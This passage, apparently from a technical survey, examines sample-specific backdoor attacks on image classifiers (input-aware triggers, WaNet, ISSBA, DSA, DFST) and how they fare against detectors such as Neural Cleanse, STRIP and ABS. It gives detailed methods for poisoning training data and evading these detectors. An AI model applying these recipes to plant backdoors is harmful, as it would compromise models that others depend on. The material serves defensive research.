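| **Cross-trigger accuracy** | 95.25% | 88.16% | 96.80% |
| **Clean accuracy** | 99.54% | 94.65% | 99.27% |

The attack works almost every time, but its triggers are only approximately non-reusable. On CIFAR-10, the model misclassified about one in eight images carrying a trigger made for another image, compared with one in nineteen clean images. These error rates don't show how many of the extra errors went to the target class.

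The generators computed these triggers from test images, so the classifier had never seen them. Nguyen and Tran consider the classifier's ability to generalise to new triggers very important. *Lilith* (2026), a paper on triggers that change between training and use, adds the qualification that the model has already seen thousands of varied triggers from the same generator during training.

Nguyen and Tran then ran three of the defences from the previous section. Neural Cleanse found no suspiciously small pattern on any of the datasets, as expected when no single small pattern works on every image. In the STRIP test, blending another picture into a triggered image broke the match between trigger and content, so prediction entropy had much the same range as for a clean model. With Fine-Pruning, clean accuracy was never substantially higher than the ASR, however many neurons they removed, so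 a defender could not prune away the backdoor and keep a useful model.

The paper also tested a repair method called mode connectivity, which takes two suspect models, uses clean data to find a path of low-error models between them, and picks a model from that path in the hope that it has lost the backdoor. The chosen model's error on triggered images stayed within 20 percentage points of its error on clean ones.

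Simple image processing hurt the classifier more than the attack. Light smoothing cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.65% to 69.30% but left the ASR at 99.61%. Heavier smoothing cut clean accuracy to 35.24%, and the ASR was still 99.67%. The ASR may have stayed high partly because the classifier assigns some blurred images to the target class even without a trigger, which these two measurements can't rule out.

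Grad-CAM, the heat-map method that SentiNet relies on, highlighted broad areas of the triggered road signs instead of the trigger alone. Nguyen and Tran attribute this to the matching rule, which makes the image's content as important to the prediction as the trigger.

These tests cover the defences that disturb or reconstruct a trigger, and two ways of repairing a model. They do not include Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures or any other filter for training data, because the victim never receives that data.

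### Removing one part of the training at a time

Nguyen and Tran also trained CIFAR-10 models without some of these components. Removing cross-trigger mode left clean accuracy and ASR unchanged but lowered cross-trigger accuracy to around 10%, about what a ten-class model would score if it assigned every image to the target class. The triggers had become reusable across images, and Neural Cleanse gave the model an anomaly index of 9.43, far above the cutoff of 2.

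This experiment is the most informative because the model was trained with the diversity loss, which was meant to make its triggers vary from image to image. Neural Cleanse could still find one small pattern that worked across images, so varying the pixels was not enough to evade it.

The result also matters for benchmarks that use the attack. In a later test on CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues found that STRIP flagged 99.8% of the poisoned images, the opposite of the original result. Their published settings list correctly labelled trigger images for other attacks but none for this one. This suggests, but does not prove, that they left out the cross-trigger images. If they did, the triggers they tested may have been reusable.

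Without the diversity loss, training failed, and clean accuracy, ASR and cross-trigger accuracy all stayed at 10%. The generator produced the same pattern for every image, so attack mode and cross-trigger mode gave identical inputs different labels. A car with the pattern was labelled "aeroplane" in attack mode and "automobile" in cross-trigger mode. This contradiction explains the failure on triggered images, but it's less obvious why the model also failed to learn the clean images, which made up 80% of its training and had consistent labels.

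With both components removed, the contradiction disappeared. The generator again produced a single pattern, and the result behaved like an ordinary BadNets model.

The last experiment varied the frequency of each triggered mode from 2.5% to 50%. More cross-trigger training raised cross-trigger accuracy from about 80% to 93%. More attack training brought the ASR close to 100%. It also improved cross-trigger accuracy, which surprised Nguyen and Tran. One possible reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise a mismatch only after it has trained on enough matches.

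### A visible trigger, and a simpler alternative

Input-aware triggers are easy to see. Nguyen and Tran describe the patterns as unnatural and list realism as future work, and Wu and colleagues class the trigger as visible. A conference reviewer of Nguyen and Tran's paper called it "very visible" and also objected that an attacker can already fool an ordinary model with an adversarial example, an image altered by a small change computed to cause a mistake. Such changes also differ from image to image, and they require no poisoning.

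The objection has some force, because an attacker who trained the model can keep a copy and needs nothing else to compute adversarial examples. Nguyen and Tran had presented the resemblance to adversarial noise as an advantage, since it makes the triggers harder to identify. Their reply did not convince the reviewer, because the attack requires more control over the model than adversarial examples do, yet leaves more visible marks. The published experiments compare the attack with BadNets and include no adversarial examples.

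### WaNet: bending the image

Nguyen and Tran addressed the trigger's visibility the following year. *WaNet* (2021) warps the image slightly instead of adding anything to it, on the theory that people notice foreign objects more easily than small distortions.

The bend comes from a warping field M, which gives each position in the new image a small offset. To fill in a pixel, the attacker looks up the original image at the offset position and, if that falls between pixels, averages the nearest ones. The field is

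M = φ(↑(ψ(R) × s))

R is a coarse grid of random offsets, each with a horizontal and vertical part. The function ψ divides them by their average size, and s sets the strength of the warp. The arrow means smooth interpolation from the coarse grid to every pixel, and φ limits the offsets so that none points outside the picture. Interpolating from a few points makes neighbouring pixels move together, so edges curve gently instead of breaking up.

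The attacker generates M once and uses it for every image. Wu and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both still class WaNet as sample-specific. The pixel changes do differ between images, since the same bend alters a road sign and a dog in different places. But WaNet would not meet the strict definition from the input-aware paper, because the same M works on every image.

WaNet's version of cross-trigger mode is noise mode, in which some training images are warped using M with random noise added and keep their correct labels. A model trained without these images had similar clean accuracy and ASR, but it had learned to recognise fine pixel artefacts left by the warping instead of the warp itself. Neural Cleanse detected this model because it could reproduce the artefacts with a few scattered points. With noise mode, the smallest pattern Neural Cleanse found was about as large as for a clean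 model.

The attack success rate was between 98.78% and 99.86% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a set of celebrity faces. Accuracy on images with a randomly altered warp was close to accuracy on clean images (93.55% and 94.15% on CIFAR-10). When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, 96% were still classified as the target class.

In a visibility test, 40 people heard an explanation of the attack and then tried to separate 25 road signs from 25 poisoned copies. They got 28.0% of the answers wrong for WaNet and at most 7.7% wrong for four older attacks, including patches and overlays. They accepted 38.6% of WaNet's warped signs as genuine, where guessing would give 50%. The signs they caught most often had a circle that wasn't quite round or an edge that curved. The test did not include the input-aware attack.

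WaNet also needs less control than Nguyen and Tran assume. Their threat model has the attacker run the whole training process, but *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) observes that they changed only the training data and kept the standard loss, schedule and architecture. A data contributor could in principle supply the same images, although in the original setup 10% of the training images carried the trigger and another 20% a noisy warp.

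Training-data filters matter because a poison-only version is possible, and Nguyen and Tran ran one test of this kind. They projected the latent representations of 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images onto the direction of greatest variance, as Spectral Signatures does, and the two groups overlapped completely. Nguyen and Tran suggest that older attacks leave a spectral trace because a few neurons dominate the backdoor, and that WaNet has no such neurons. But their test examined only one direction. Activation Clustering, which uses several, flagged 94.8% of WaNet's poisoned samples when Qi and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10.

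## ISSBA: triggers hidden by steganography

WaNet changes different pixels in each image but applies the same warp every time. ISSBA, which some benchmarks call SSBA, instead hides the same short string in every poisoned image. A neural network encodes the string as faint noise that depends on the image.

### Writing a string into a picture

Steganography means hiding data inside other data. Li and colleagues took ISSBA's design from *StegaStamp* (Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng, 2019), which was meant to let printed photographs carry invisible web links that a phone camera could read.

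The system has two networks, which train together. The encoder receives a picture and a string of 100 bits and produces a residual, a faint layer of noise the size of the picture. Adding the residual to the picture gives the encoded image. The decoder receives only the encoded image and tries to recover the bits. Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = λ_R L_R + λ_P L_P + λ_C L_C + λ_M L_M

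L_R is the L2 loss, the sum of the residual's squared values, so large changes to a pixel raise it the most. L_P is LPIPS, a perceptual loss that compares the activations the original and encoded images produce in a separate, pretrained network. It penalises changes that alter how the picture looks, even if the pixel values barely change. L_C comes from a critic, a third network that learns to tell encoded images from originals. The encoder lowers this loss by making them harder to tell apart. L_M is the cross-entropy between the true bits and the decoder's estimates, and it rises when the decoder gets bits wrong.

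A residual of zero would be ideal for the first three losses, but the decoder would have nothing to read. The fourth loss forces the encoder to leave a trace, while the others keep that trace inconspicuous in the particular picture. The trace can survive being photographed. Tancik and colleagues simulated blur, colour shifts and compression during training, and their decoder recovered an average of 98.7% of the bits from 1,890 photographs of printed or displayed images.

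### How the classifier learns the link

The ISSBA attacker picks a string to represent the target class, such as the class's name, its number or even a random character. The attacker encodes the string into some of the training images, changes their labels to the target class and passes on the dataset. The victim trains an ordinary classifier on it with an ordinary loss and never receives the string or the decoder.

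Suppose the target class is "goldfish" and the poisoned images show bees and dumbbells. The objects' shapes don't predict "goldfish", and neither does any fixed set of pixels, because the noise differs from image to image. But the encoder embedded the same bits in every poisoned image, and the decoder's success shows that a neural network can compute those bits from the image. The classifier can lower its loss by learning a similar computation. Its task is easier than the decoder's because it only has to detect the hidden message, not decode it.

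### A definition that asks very little

Let G be the process that poisons an image and T(G(x)) the trigger that the poisoned version of x contains. In these terms, the definition that Li and colleagues use requires only that

T(G(xᵢ)) ≠ T(G(xⱼ)) whenever xᵢ ≠ xⱼ

A slightly modified BadNets patch could meet this condition on a whole dataset. In a white square of 20 × 20 pixels, the attacker could choose 17 pixels and either leave each one white or make it one brightness level darker. There are 2¹⁷, or 131,072, such squares, enough for each of 100,000 training images to have its own. Nobody could see the difference, and a classifier would almost certainly treat the squares as identical. Neural Cleanse should find this trigger as easily as the original patch.

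### Results on objects and faces

Li and colleagues tested the attack on two image sets. One had 100,000 training images in 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The other had about 30,400 training images of 100 people from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity faces. They poisoned 10% of each set and trained ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier.

| Measure | BadNets | Blended | ISSBA |
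|---|---|---|---|
| **ASR, ImageNet** | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| **ASR, faces** | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| **Clean accuracy, ImageNet** | 85.9% | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| **Clean accuracy, faces** | 96.0% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| **PSNR, ImageNet** | 25.6 | 45.8 | 27.2 |
| **PSNR, faces** | 25.6 | 45.7 | 28.7 |
| **Largest pixel change, ImageNet** | 236 | 23 | 83 |
| **Largest pixel change, faces** | 230 | 23 | 91 |

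Models trained on clean data had accuracies of 85.8% and 97.3%, so ISSBA cost less than one percentage point on either dataset.

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures in decibels how similar two images are, with higher values meaning more similar. ISSBA's PSNR of 27.2 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 11 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 1.3 levels for Blended. The comparison favors Blended because its trigger in this experiment was a faint square in one corner, covering less than 1% of the picture. Li and colleagues point out, using example pictures, that the square is still obvious against a dark background, while ISSBA's images look natural.

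ISSBA's noise is hard to see, but it isn't small. *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (Zhong, Qian and Zhang, 2022) found that ISSBA changed more than 90% of pixel values. The change was five levels or more for 39% of the values in road-sign images and 45% of those in face images.

With 2% of the training set poisoned, the ASR was still above 95% on both datasets. That rate is high relative to the size of the target class. Each ImageNet class had 500 images, and at 2% the target class received 2,000 poisoned images, four times its original number. At 10%, it received 10,000.

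Later tests at lower poisoning rates gave conflicting results. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger*, poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and measured an ASR of 0.76% for ISSBA with ResNet-18. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, used the same dataset, rate and architecture and measured 84.1%, falling to 48.3% at a rate of 0.5%. Faint noise may partly explain the 2023 result, since the largest pixel change was about 13 levels, compared with 83 and 91 in the original experiments. Architecture also mattered. On a set of 20 faces, the same faint noise reached an ASR of 87.5% with VGG-16 but only 1.0% with ResNet-18. A benchmark that includes ISSBA therefore has to report its ASR, because a filter that looks for the trigger's effect on the model cannot work if the model never learned the backdoor.

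### The original defence tests

Li and colleagues argue that existing defences worked mostly because every poisoned image carried the same trigger. They tested six defences and reported scores, curves and heat maps instead of true and false positive rates.

After Fine-Pruning removed 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, the ASR of Blended fell below 10%, while ISSBA's stayed above 95%. Entropy under STRIP was higher for ISSBA than for the two baselines, and SentiNet's heat maps did not identify a trigger region. The DF-TND defence computes a perturbation that disrupts the model's answers, then checks whether one class's score rises far more than the others. It did not identify the target class, even after Li and colleagues tuned its settings in the defender's favour.

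Neural Cleanse gave ISSBA a lower anomaly index than the baselines on ResNet-18, but the highest index of the three attacks on faces with VGG-16. Li and colleagues still count the VGG-16 result as resistance because the reconstructed pattern looked nothing like the real trigger. The mismatch matters to a defender who wants to recover the trigger, but Neural Cleanse uses only the index to flag a backdoor.

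Li and colleagues tried only one training-data filter, Spectral Signatures, on 50 clean and 50 poisoned images. Some clean images had unexpectedly high outlier scores, which they treat as a failure of the defence. The small sample could explain this, but so could the amount of poison. The method relies on most of a class being clean, whereas about 95% of the ImageNet images labelled with the target class were poisoned. If the clean and poisoned groups are a distance d apart, the class average lies 20/21 of the way towards the poison. Ignoring other variation, a clean image then scores about 0.91d² and a poisoned one about 0.002d². Clean images would look like outliers because the groups were well separated, and a fixed patch at the same poisoning rate would cause the same reversal. If the average came from the hundred test images alone, both groups would score the same. Either way, high scores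 for clean images do not show that the poison had blended in with them.

### Moving a trigger to another image

Li and colleagues also checked whether each trigger worked only on its own image. For every test image, they chose another at random, computed the noise for that second image and added it to the first.

| | Trigger made for the image | Trigger made for another image |
|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | 99.5% | 23.3% |
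| **Faces** | 100% | 98.1% |

The triggers for face images differed from image to image, as the definition requires, but the model responded to nearly all of them on nearly any face. Li and colleagues suggest that the learned trigger generalises better because faces resemble each other. They had also aligned and cropped the photographs, which probably helped. With the eyes and mouth in much the same place each time, the encoder would have little variation to adapt its noise to.

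The ImageNet triggers were much more specific to their images, but 23.3% is still well above the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200 classes. Nguyen and Tran trained their model to reject triggers moved from other images. ISSBA's poisoned data contains no examples that would teach this, so any failure of its triggers to transfer is a side effect of the encoder and the images.

The result also weakens the explanation that ISSBA gets past defences because its triggers vary between images. If 98.1% of moved triggers work on faces, this variation can't be the main reason that STRIP and SentiNet did poorly there. The form of the noise is a more likely reason. The noise covers the whole image, so SentiNet has no compact region to cut out, and STRIP's blending weakens it. The exclusiveness test added the noise at full strength to an otherwise untouched image, so a trigger that works in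 that test can still fail after blending.

### What the shared string gives a defender

Two further experiments suggest that the model had learned something common to all the triggers. Li and colleagues poisoned the face dataset using an encoder they had trained on ImageNet, and the ASR was 99.5%. They also added triggers to 1,000 images of random pixels, and the backdoored models assigned at least 99.9% of these to the target class. The paper gives no result for the same images without triggers, so some of them might have received the target class anyway. But triggers worked just as often on 1,000 photographs from another dataset, Microsoft COCO.

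The string may not be the only signal the triggers share. In *Where the Devil Hides*, Yuan, Dong and Li (2025) adapted the design to attack deepfake detectors. Li was also the first author of the ISSBA paper. They wanted a backdoor activated only by a secret passcode, but noted that each trigger carries a "fingerprint" of the generator as well as the passcode. A model could learn to respond to the fingerprint and ignore the passcode. To prevent this, they added correctly labeled images with triggers made from wrong passcodes, much like the cross-trigger images in the input-aware attack.

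In the dirty-label version, the right passcode then worked at least 98.8% of the time on eight detectors, and wrong ones worked at most 2.2% of the time. The stated poisoning rate was 5%, but to get this control the attacker also put wrong passcodes on half of all the real faces, altering more than a quarter of the training set in total. ISSBA uses one string and no training images with wrong strings, so its model could respond to any string from the same encoder. Yuan and colleagues varied the number of extra images but always included some, so their results don't show how strong the fingerprint is by itself.

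Noise that looks different in each image can still have a common cause and a common effect, because the images share a string and a fingerprint. *GhostEncoder* (2023) uses this in self-supervised learning, where a network learns to represent images without labels. Its version of the attack works with any string, provided that all the backdoored images carry the same one. A defender's filter that examines latent representations might find these images as a group without knowing the string or the encoder, but a shared signal doesn't guarantee that the group will be far enough from the clean images to be detected.

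The fingerprint might also be visible without a backdoored model. Zhong and colleagues tested a frequency-based detector, which told clean images from ISSBA's with 94.8% accuracy on road signs and 85.3% on faces (guessing would give 50%). Their own attack, designed to leave fewer traces, computes a separate pattern for each image but changes pixels by only one level. The detector did no better than chance against it.

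Zhong and colleagues also controlled the training and added a loss that pulled the latent representations of triggered images towards those of clean images in the target class. When they removed this loss, pruning 504 neurons cut the ASR to 23.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points. The triggers were still nearly invisible and different for every image, but the backdoor depended on neurons that the defender could remove.

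*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ten other attacks. The attacks that changed the image least, including WaNet, often left clear traces in the latent representation or in the model's parameters.

### From hidden strings to sparse regions

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) extracted 89 trained models from 38,387 apps and retrained suitable ones with steganographic triggers like ISSBA's. The average ASR was 12.5% higher than that of DeepPayload, an earlier attack that attaches a separate trigger detector to the model. Wei and colleagues say the attacker's secret is now the generator and its string rather than the trigger. Because the attacker controls training, the results provide little evidence about filters for training data.

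DSA, the density-aware sample-specific attack of 2026, drops the string altogether. Its generator computes a small change for each image that moves it to a region where clean images are rare. Wang and colleagues derive this goal from the behaviour of an ideal classifier. Let ρ be the poisoning rate, p(x) the density of clean images at x, q(x) the density of triggered ones, and c(x) the probability of the target class according to a clean model. The poisoned model then gives the target class a probability of

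[(1 − ρ) p(x) c(x) + ρ q(x)] / [(1 − ρ) p(x) + ρ q(x)]

If ρ is 1% and c(x) is zero, the probability is 1% where clean and triggered images are equally dense, and about 91% where triggered images are a thousand times denser. Placing triggered images in regions with few clean images therefore strengthens the backdoor while leaving predictions on ordinary images almost unchanged. It should also make the backdoor harder to remove by fine-tuning, because a defender's clean images provide little information about those regions.

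Across four datasets and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%, DSA's attack success rate (ASR) was at least 97.8% before any defence. Wang and colleagues then applied feature shift tuning, which retrains the model on a small clean set. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, this left DSA with an ASR of 87.8%, ISSBA with 0.1% and the best of the other attacks with 13.8%. According to the paper's summary, DSA's lead after fine-tuning was 50 to 85 percentage points, but on TinyImageNet with 0.5% poisoning it was only about 30. In some cases ISSBA did better than DSA: on German road signs with 5% poisoning, two other forms of fine-tuning left ISSBA with ASRs of 90.1% and 88.4%, and DSA with 74.8% and 69.1%.

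DSA also withstood pruning, Neural Cleanse and STRIP. SampDetox, which cleans samples by perturbing them, was more effective, cutting DSA's ASR on CIFAR-10 to 17.0%. Wang and colleagues did not test Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures or any other filter that looks for a separate latent group. Those tests would be especially informative because moving triggered images away from clean ones could make them easier for such a filter to find. But DSA estimates density from the images themselves, so its triggered images need not be isolated in the victim's latent representation.

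## DFST: image style as the trigger

ISSBA and DSA keep the change to each image small. DFST, short for Deep Feature Space Trojan, makes a much larger change that is meant to look natural. It restyles a picture to look as if it were taken at sunset, and the model assigns any picture in that style to the target class. Sunset light changes a white van and a green field differently, so the pixel changes vary from image to image even though the style is the same.

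### Learning a style without matching photographs

Cheng and colleagues had no pairs of photographs showing the same scene at noon and at sunset, from which a network could easily learn to restyle pictures. They instead used CycleGAN, which learns from two unrelated sets of images. The first set was 10% of the images in each class of the classifier's training data, and the second was 250 sunset photographs from a public weather collection.

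CycleGAN trains two generators. G_AB turns an ordinary picture into a sunset picture, and G_BA does the reverse. Two further networks, the discriminators, learn to tell real images of each kind from generated ones. The total loss is

L = L_GAN(G_AB) + L_GAN(G_BA) + α L_cyc + β L_id

L_GAN is low when a generator's output fools the discriminator. On its own, it would let G_AB turn every lorry into the same beach at dusk. The cycle loss prevents this:

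L_cyc = E‖G_BA(G_AB(a)) − a‖₁ + E‖G_AB(G_BA(b)) − b‖₁

E is the average over images, with a from set A and b from set B. Passing a picture of a lorry through both generators must return the same lorry, so the sunset version has to preserve it. L_id penalises a generator for changing a picture that already has the right style.

The attacker uses G_AB as the trigger generator. One generator serves every image, much as one warp does in WaNet.

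### A broad definition

Cheng and colleagues define a feature-space attack by the loose condition described earlier: if T is the function that adds the trigger, the difference between T(x) and x must not be constant. Despite the name, this definition doesn't mention the latent representation, and they say it includes existing pixel-based attacks. They also say that a poorly designed T, such as one whose changes are linear combinations of the input, would probably be conspicuous and easy to defend against. DFST therefore depends on T being complex and on the classifier learning more than the simplest part of T.

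### Why poisoning alone is not enough

The attack begins as ordinary dirty-label poisoning. For CIFAR-10, Cheng and colleagues applied a sunset style to 100 images from each class, 2% of the training set in total, and gave them the target label. A model trained on this data soon had a high ASR, but it had not necessarily learned the style. The restyled images also had a purplish tint, which predicted the target label just as well and was easier to learn. In one example, a simple colour filter that turned images purple was enough to activate the backdoor.

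A defender can recover such a filter with ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), a scanner for finished models. ABS raises the activation of individual neurons while the model processes clean images. If this pushes the images towards a wrong class, ABS uses the neurons responsible to guide a search for a trigger. The search resembles the one in Neural Cleanse, but can also find a simple filter that transforms the whole picture. ABS flagged five of nine DFST models that had only been poisoned, and in each of the five, between one and five neurons led it to a working trigger.

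### Controlled detoxification

To remove these simple features, Cheng and colleagues follow the poisoning with a loop they call controlled detoxification. The attacker first compares each neuron's activation on an original image, a(x), with its activation on the restyled version, a(T(x)). A neuron counts as compromised if the increase δ = a(T(x)) − a(x) meets two conditions:

δ > λ a_max and δ > γ a(x)

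Here a_max is the highest activation in the neuron's layer on the original image, and λ and γ are thresholds. The condition with γ selects neurons whose activation rises sharply. The condition with λ excludes those whose activation stays very low, since a rise from 0.01 to 0.05 is fivefold but unlikely to affect the model's output. In a convolutional layer, a whole feature map counts as one neuron.

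The attacker then trains a feature injector, a small network that adds to a clean picture whatever the compromised neuron responds to. Its training minimises

cost = −w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ − w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

where the w's are weights. The four terms have different purposes:

- f₁ is the compromised neuron's activation. Raising it makes the injector add the feature that this neuron encodes.
- f₂ is the change in the other neurons' activations. Keeping it small discourages unrelated features.
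- f₃ is the structural similarity (SSIM) between the original and altered pictures. Keeping it high preserves the picture's content. A pixel-by-pixel distance would be less useful, because a change of style alters most pixels even when the pictures look alike.
- f₄ is the negative logarithm of the target class's probability. Lowering it ensures that the feature activates the backdoor.

Finally, the attacker runs clean images through the injector, gives the results their correct labels and retrains the classifier on them. If the classifier has learned that purple means "aeroplane", the injector produces purple lorries, which the attacker labels "truck". The sunset lorries in the training set are still labelled "aeroplane", so colour no longer separates the two groups and the classifier has to use something else in the sunset style. The cross-trigger images in the input-aware attack similarly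 use correct labels to stop the classifier from relying on an easier rule.

The attacker repeats the poisoning and detoxification until the injector can no longer find a suitable feature or the computing budget runs out. In the published example, the first two rounds exposed mainly colour filters, and the third exposed a subtler feature. Simple features may remain when the loop ends, because the injector can find only features it can produce, and Cheng and colleagues made it slightly simpler than the trigger generator.

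Over successive rounds of detoxification, the number of compromised neurons fell, especially in the early layers. The number from which the injector could recover a working trigger fell faster. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the remaining neurons encode the trigger jointly, so examining them one at a time no longer reveals it. This should help the attack evade ABS, but it is less likely to help against Activation Clustering or Spectral Signatures, which analyze a late layer's neurons together. Detoxification might even move more of the trigger's signal into the layers those filters use.

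### Results on nine models

Cheng and colleagues tested nine classifiers. The table gives their results after poisoning but before detoxification. The last column is the share of restyled images that the original, clean model still classified correctly.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy before attack | Clean accuracy after attack | ASR | Restyled images recognised by clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
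| **CIFAR-10, NiN** | 91.4% | 91.6% | 97.8% | 55% |
| **CIFAR-10, VGG** | 92.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% | 61% |
| **CIFAR-10, ResNet32** | 91.8% | 92.2% | 98.5% | 58% |
| **GTSRB, NiN** | 96.3% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 58% |
| **GTSRB, VGG** | 97.3% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 88% |
| **GTSRB, ResNet32** | 96.7% | 96.9% | 99.9% | 79% |
| **VGG-Face, VGG** | 83.1% | 80.7% | 85.2% | 81% |
| **VGG-Face, ResNet50** | 81.9% | 79.4% | 92.0% | 74% |
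| **ImageNet, ResNet101** | 91.2% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 65% |

The paper describes testing on 200 randomly chosen images per application. A single run on 200 images can only give multiples of 0.5%, not a figure such as 99.9%, so some results probably come from more images or from several runs. Detoxification did not weaken the backdoor much. The six detoxified models for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB had ASRs between 97.0% and 99.9%.

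Cheng and colleagues use the last column as evidence of stealth. They call a trigger stealthy if the altered picture still looks like a member of its original class, so that a perfect classifier would give it the same label. The clean models misclassified many restyled images, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to a lack of sunset pictures in the training data. Even so, eight of the nine models classified more images correctly with DFST than with an Instagram filter or an attack that adds a faint reflection. On ImageNet, accuracy was slightly lower with DFST.

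DFST changes pixel values a lot. On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues measured a PSNR of 14.0 dB for DFST, a typical change of about 51 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 25.8 dB, or about 13 levels, for BadNets. Real evening light would also change most pixels, so a low PSNR doesn't mean a person would find the picture suspicious. Cheng and colleagues argue from example pictures that DFST's images look natural, but they report no test with human viewers.

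### The original scanner tests

After detoxification, ABS flagged none of the nine models. Neural Cleanse gave them anomaly indices between 1.31 and 1.92, below its cutoff of 2. It missed them because a pattern must be large to imitate a change to the whole image. The paper gives only one set of indices, so it doesn't show whether detoxification affected Neural Cleanse's results.

The third scanner, ULP (Universal Litmus Patterns), learns a set of test images that produce different outputs in clean and backdoored models. Cheng and colleagues trained it on 500 models of each kind from TrojAI, a US government competition in backdoor detection. It reached 95% accuracy on those models but flagged none of the three DFST models they tried. None of the training models contained DFST, so the result shows only that ULP failed to generalise to an unfamiliar attack. Cheng and colleagues thought that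 making enough DFST models for a fairer test would take too many resources.

They also tested whether the backdoor survived adversarial training, which trains a model on images with small changes computed to cause mistakes. DFST's ASR stayed at or above 94.3%, while that of a simple colour-filter attack fell as low as 41.6%. This suggests that the detoxified models were not relying on a tint alone, although the experiment had no DFST model without detoxification for comparison. Changing brightness, saturation or contrast by 20% also left the ASR at 97% or more. Strong random noise cut one road-sign model's ASR from 99% to 71% and its clean accuracy from 92% to 65%, which contradicts the paper's claim that none of its image transformations lowered the ASR.

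None of these experiments used a training-data filter. Cheng and colleagues focused on scanners because a scanner can check a model before any triggered input arrives, unlike detectors that screen inputs at run time.

### Later attempts to detect and remove it

Much of the later evidence comes from researchers connected with the attack. DFST, BEAGLE and LOTUS have the same first author, Siyuan Cheng, and UNIT shares authors with them. DFST has a faster version that uses a ready-made style network instead of CycleGAN, so the trigger may differ between tests.

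In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) ran ABS on 30 DFST models and 30 clean ones, all for CIFAR-10. ABS missed 24 of the backdoored models and flagged one clean model. They then took ten triggered images from each of five other DFST models and separated each image into an estimated clean picture and a trigger. They used what the triggers had in common to steer ABS towards similar transformations. With this guidance, ABS missed five backdoored models and flagged no clean ones.

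The improvement depends on someone having already caught the same kind of attack. The guided search also found transformations that made clean models misclassify images. On average, its recovered triggers worked on 96% of images in backdoored models and 79% in clean ones, compared with 53% and 30% for ordinary ABS. ABS flags a model when a recovered trigger works on at least 88% of images, so the margins were fairly small, at 8 points for backdoored models and 9 for clean ones.

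A complex style may be hard for ABS to recover even without detoxification. Cheng, Tao and colleagues also tested ABS on an equal mix of clean TrojAI models and ones backdoored with Instagram filters, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Using its filter search, ABS classified 90% of models correctly when the trigger was Nashville, a simple filter that changes the values in a colour channel, but only 60% when the trigger was Toaster.

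Contrary to the original result, *LOTUS* (2024) reports that the scanners Neural Cleanse, ABS and Pixel all detected DFST in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The two results are compatible because the defender had an easier task in the later test. The trigger affected only one source class, and the scanners had 100 clean images from that class, so they didn't need to find one pattern that worked on every class. The original DFST attack covered all classes.

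According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), methods that reconstruct a trigger met their performance targets in more than half of the competition's rounds, but they assume the trigger is consistent and small. A sunset style is consistent but covers the whole image. Wang, Mei and colleagues instead search for a trigger's effect in the latent representation.

Repairing a DFST model is also harder than repairing a BadNets model. In the *LOTUS* tests, four repair methods, including fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning, left DFST with ASRs between 21.6% and 36.2% but cut the ASR of BadNets to 1.7% or less.

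*UNIT* (2024) had more success by capping how active each neuron could become. When a uniform rule set the caps, those loose enough to keep clean accuracy at 90% left the ASR at 20%, and those tight enough to cut the ASR to 4% also cut clean accuracy to 40%. UNIT instead learns a separate cap for each neuron from a small clean set and tightens the caps as far as possible without exceeding a chosen loss of accuracy. This cut the ASR from 99.8% to 4.0% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 91.6%. The backdoor evidently still depended on unusually high activations, but the defender had to judge what was unusual for each neuron separately.

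### A varied trigger with a clear latent group

The evidence most relevant to training-data filters comes from Tajalli and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18 models on four datasets with either 5% or 0.3% of the data poisoned. Even at 0.3%, DFST's attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99.7% on every dataset, while that of BadNets fell to 86.7% on one of them. The classifiers learned the style very easily, even though its pixel changes varied from image to image.

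They also measured how well the latent representation separated clean images from poisoned ones. The table gives silhouette scores, where a higher value means clearer separation.

| Attack and poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DFST, 5%** | 0.519 | 0.509 | 0.485 | 0.640 |
| **BadNets, 5%** | 0.507 | 0.511 | 0.295 | 0.588 |
| **DFST, 0.3%** | 0.339 | 0.730 | 0.630 | 0.261 |
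| **BadNets, 0.3%** | 0.355 | 0.462 | 0.463 | 0.260 |

DFST's poisoned images were about as separate from clean images as those of BadNets, and sometimes much more so. Tajalli and colleagues calculated these scores knowing which images were poisoned, so the scores don't show how many a filter would detect. They also first compressed the representations with t-SNE, a method for mapping complex data that preserves neighbourhoods better than distances. The groups might be less distinct to a filter working on the original representations.

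DFST and BadNets differed in their effect on individual neurons. A sunset changes the activations of even a clean model, so Tajalli and colleagues divided each channel's response to the trigger by the response in a clean model, then multiplied the result by an estimate of the channel's influence on later computation. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the average score was 3.7 for DFST and 16.2 for BadNets. A scanner looking for a few suspicious channels would therefore have less to find in the DFST model, even though its poisoned images formed an equally clear group. Detoxification may not explain DFST's low score, because Blended also scored 3.7 without it.

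## Clean-label attacks

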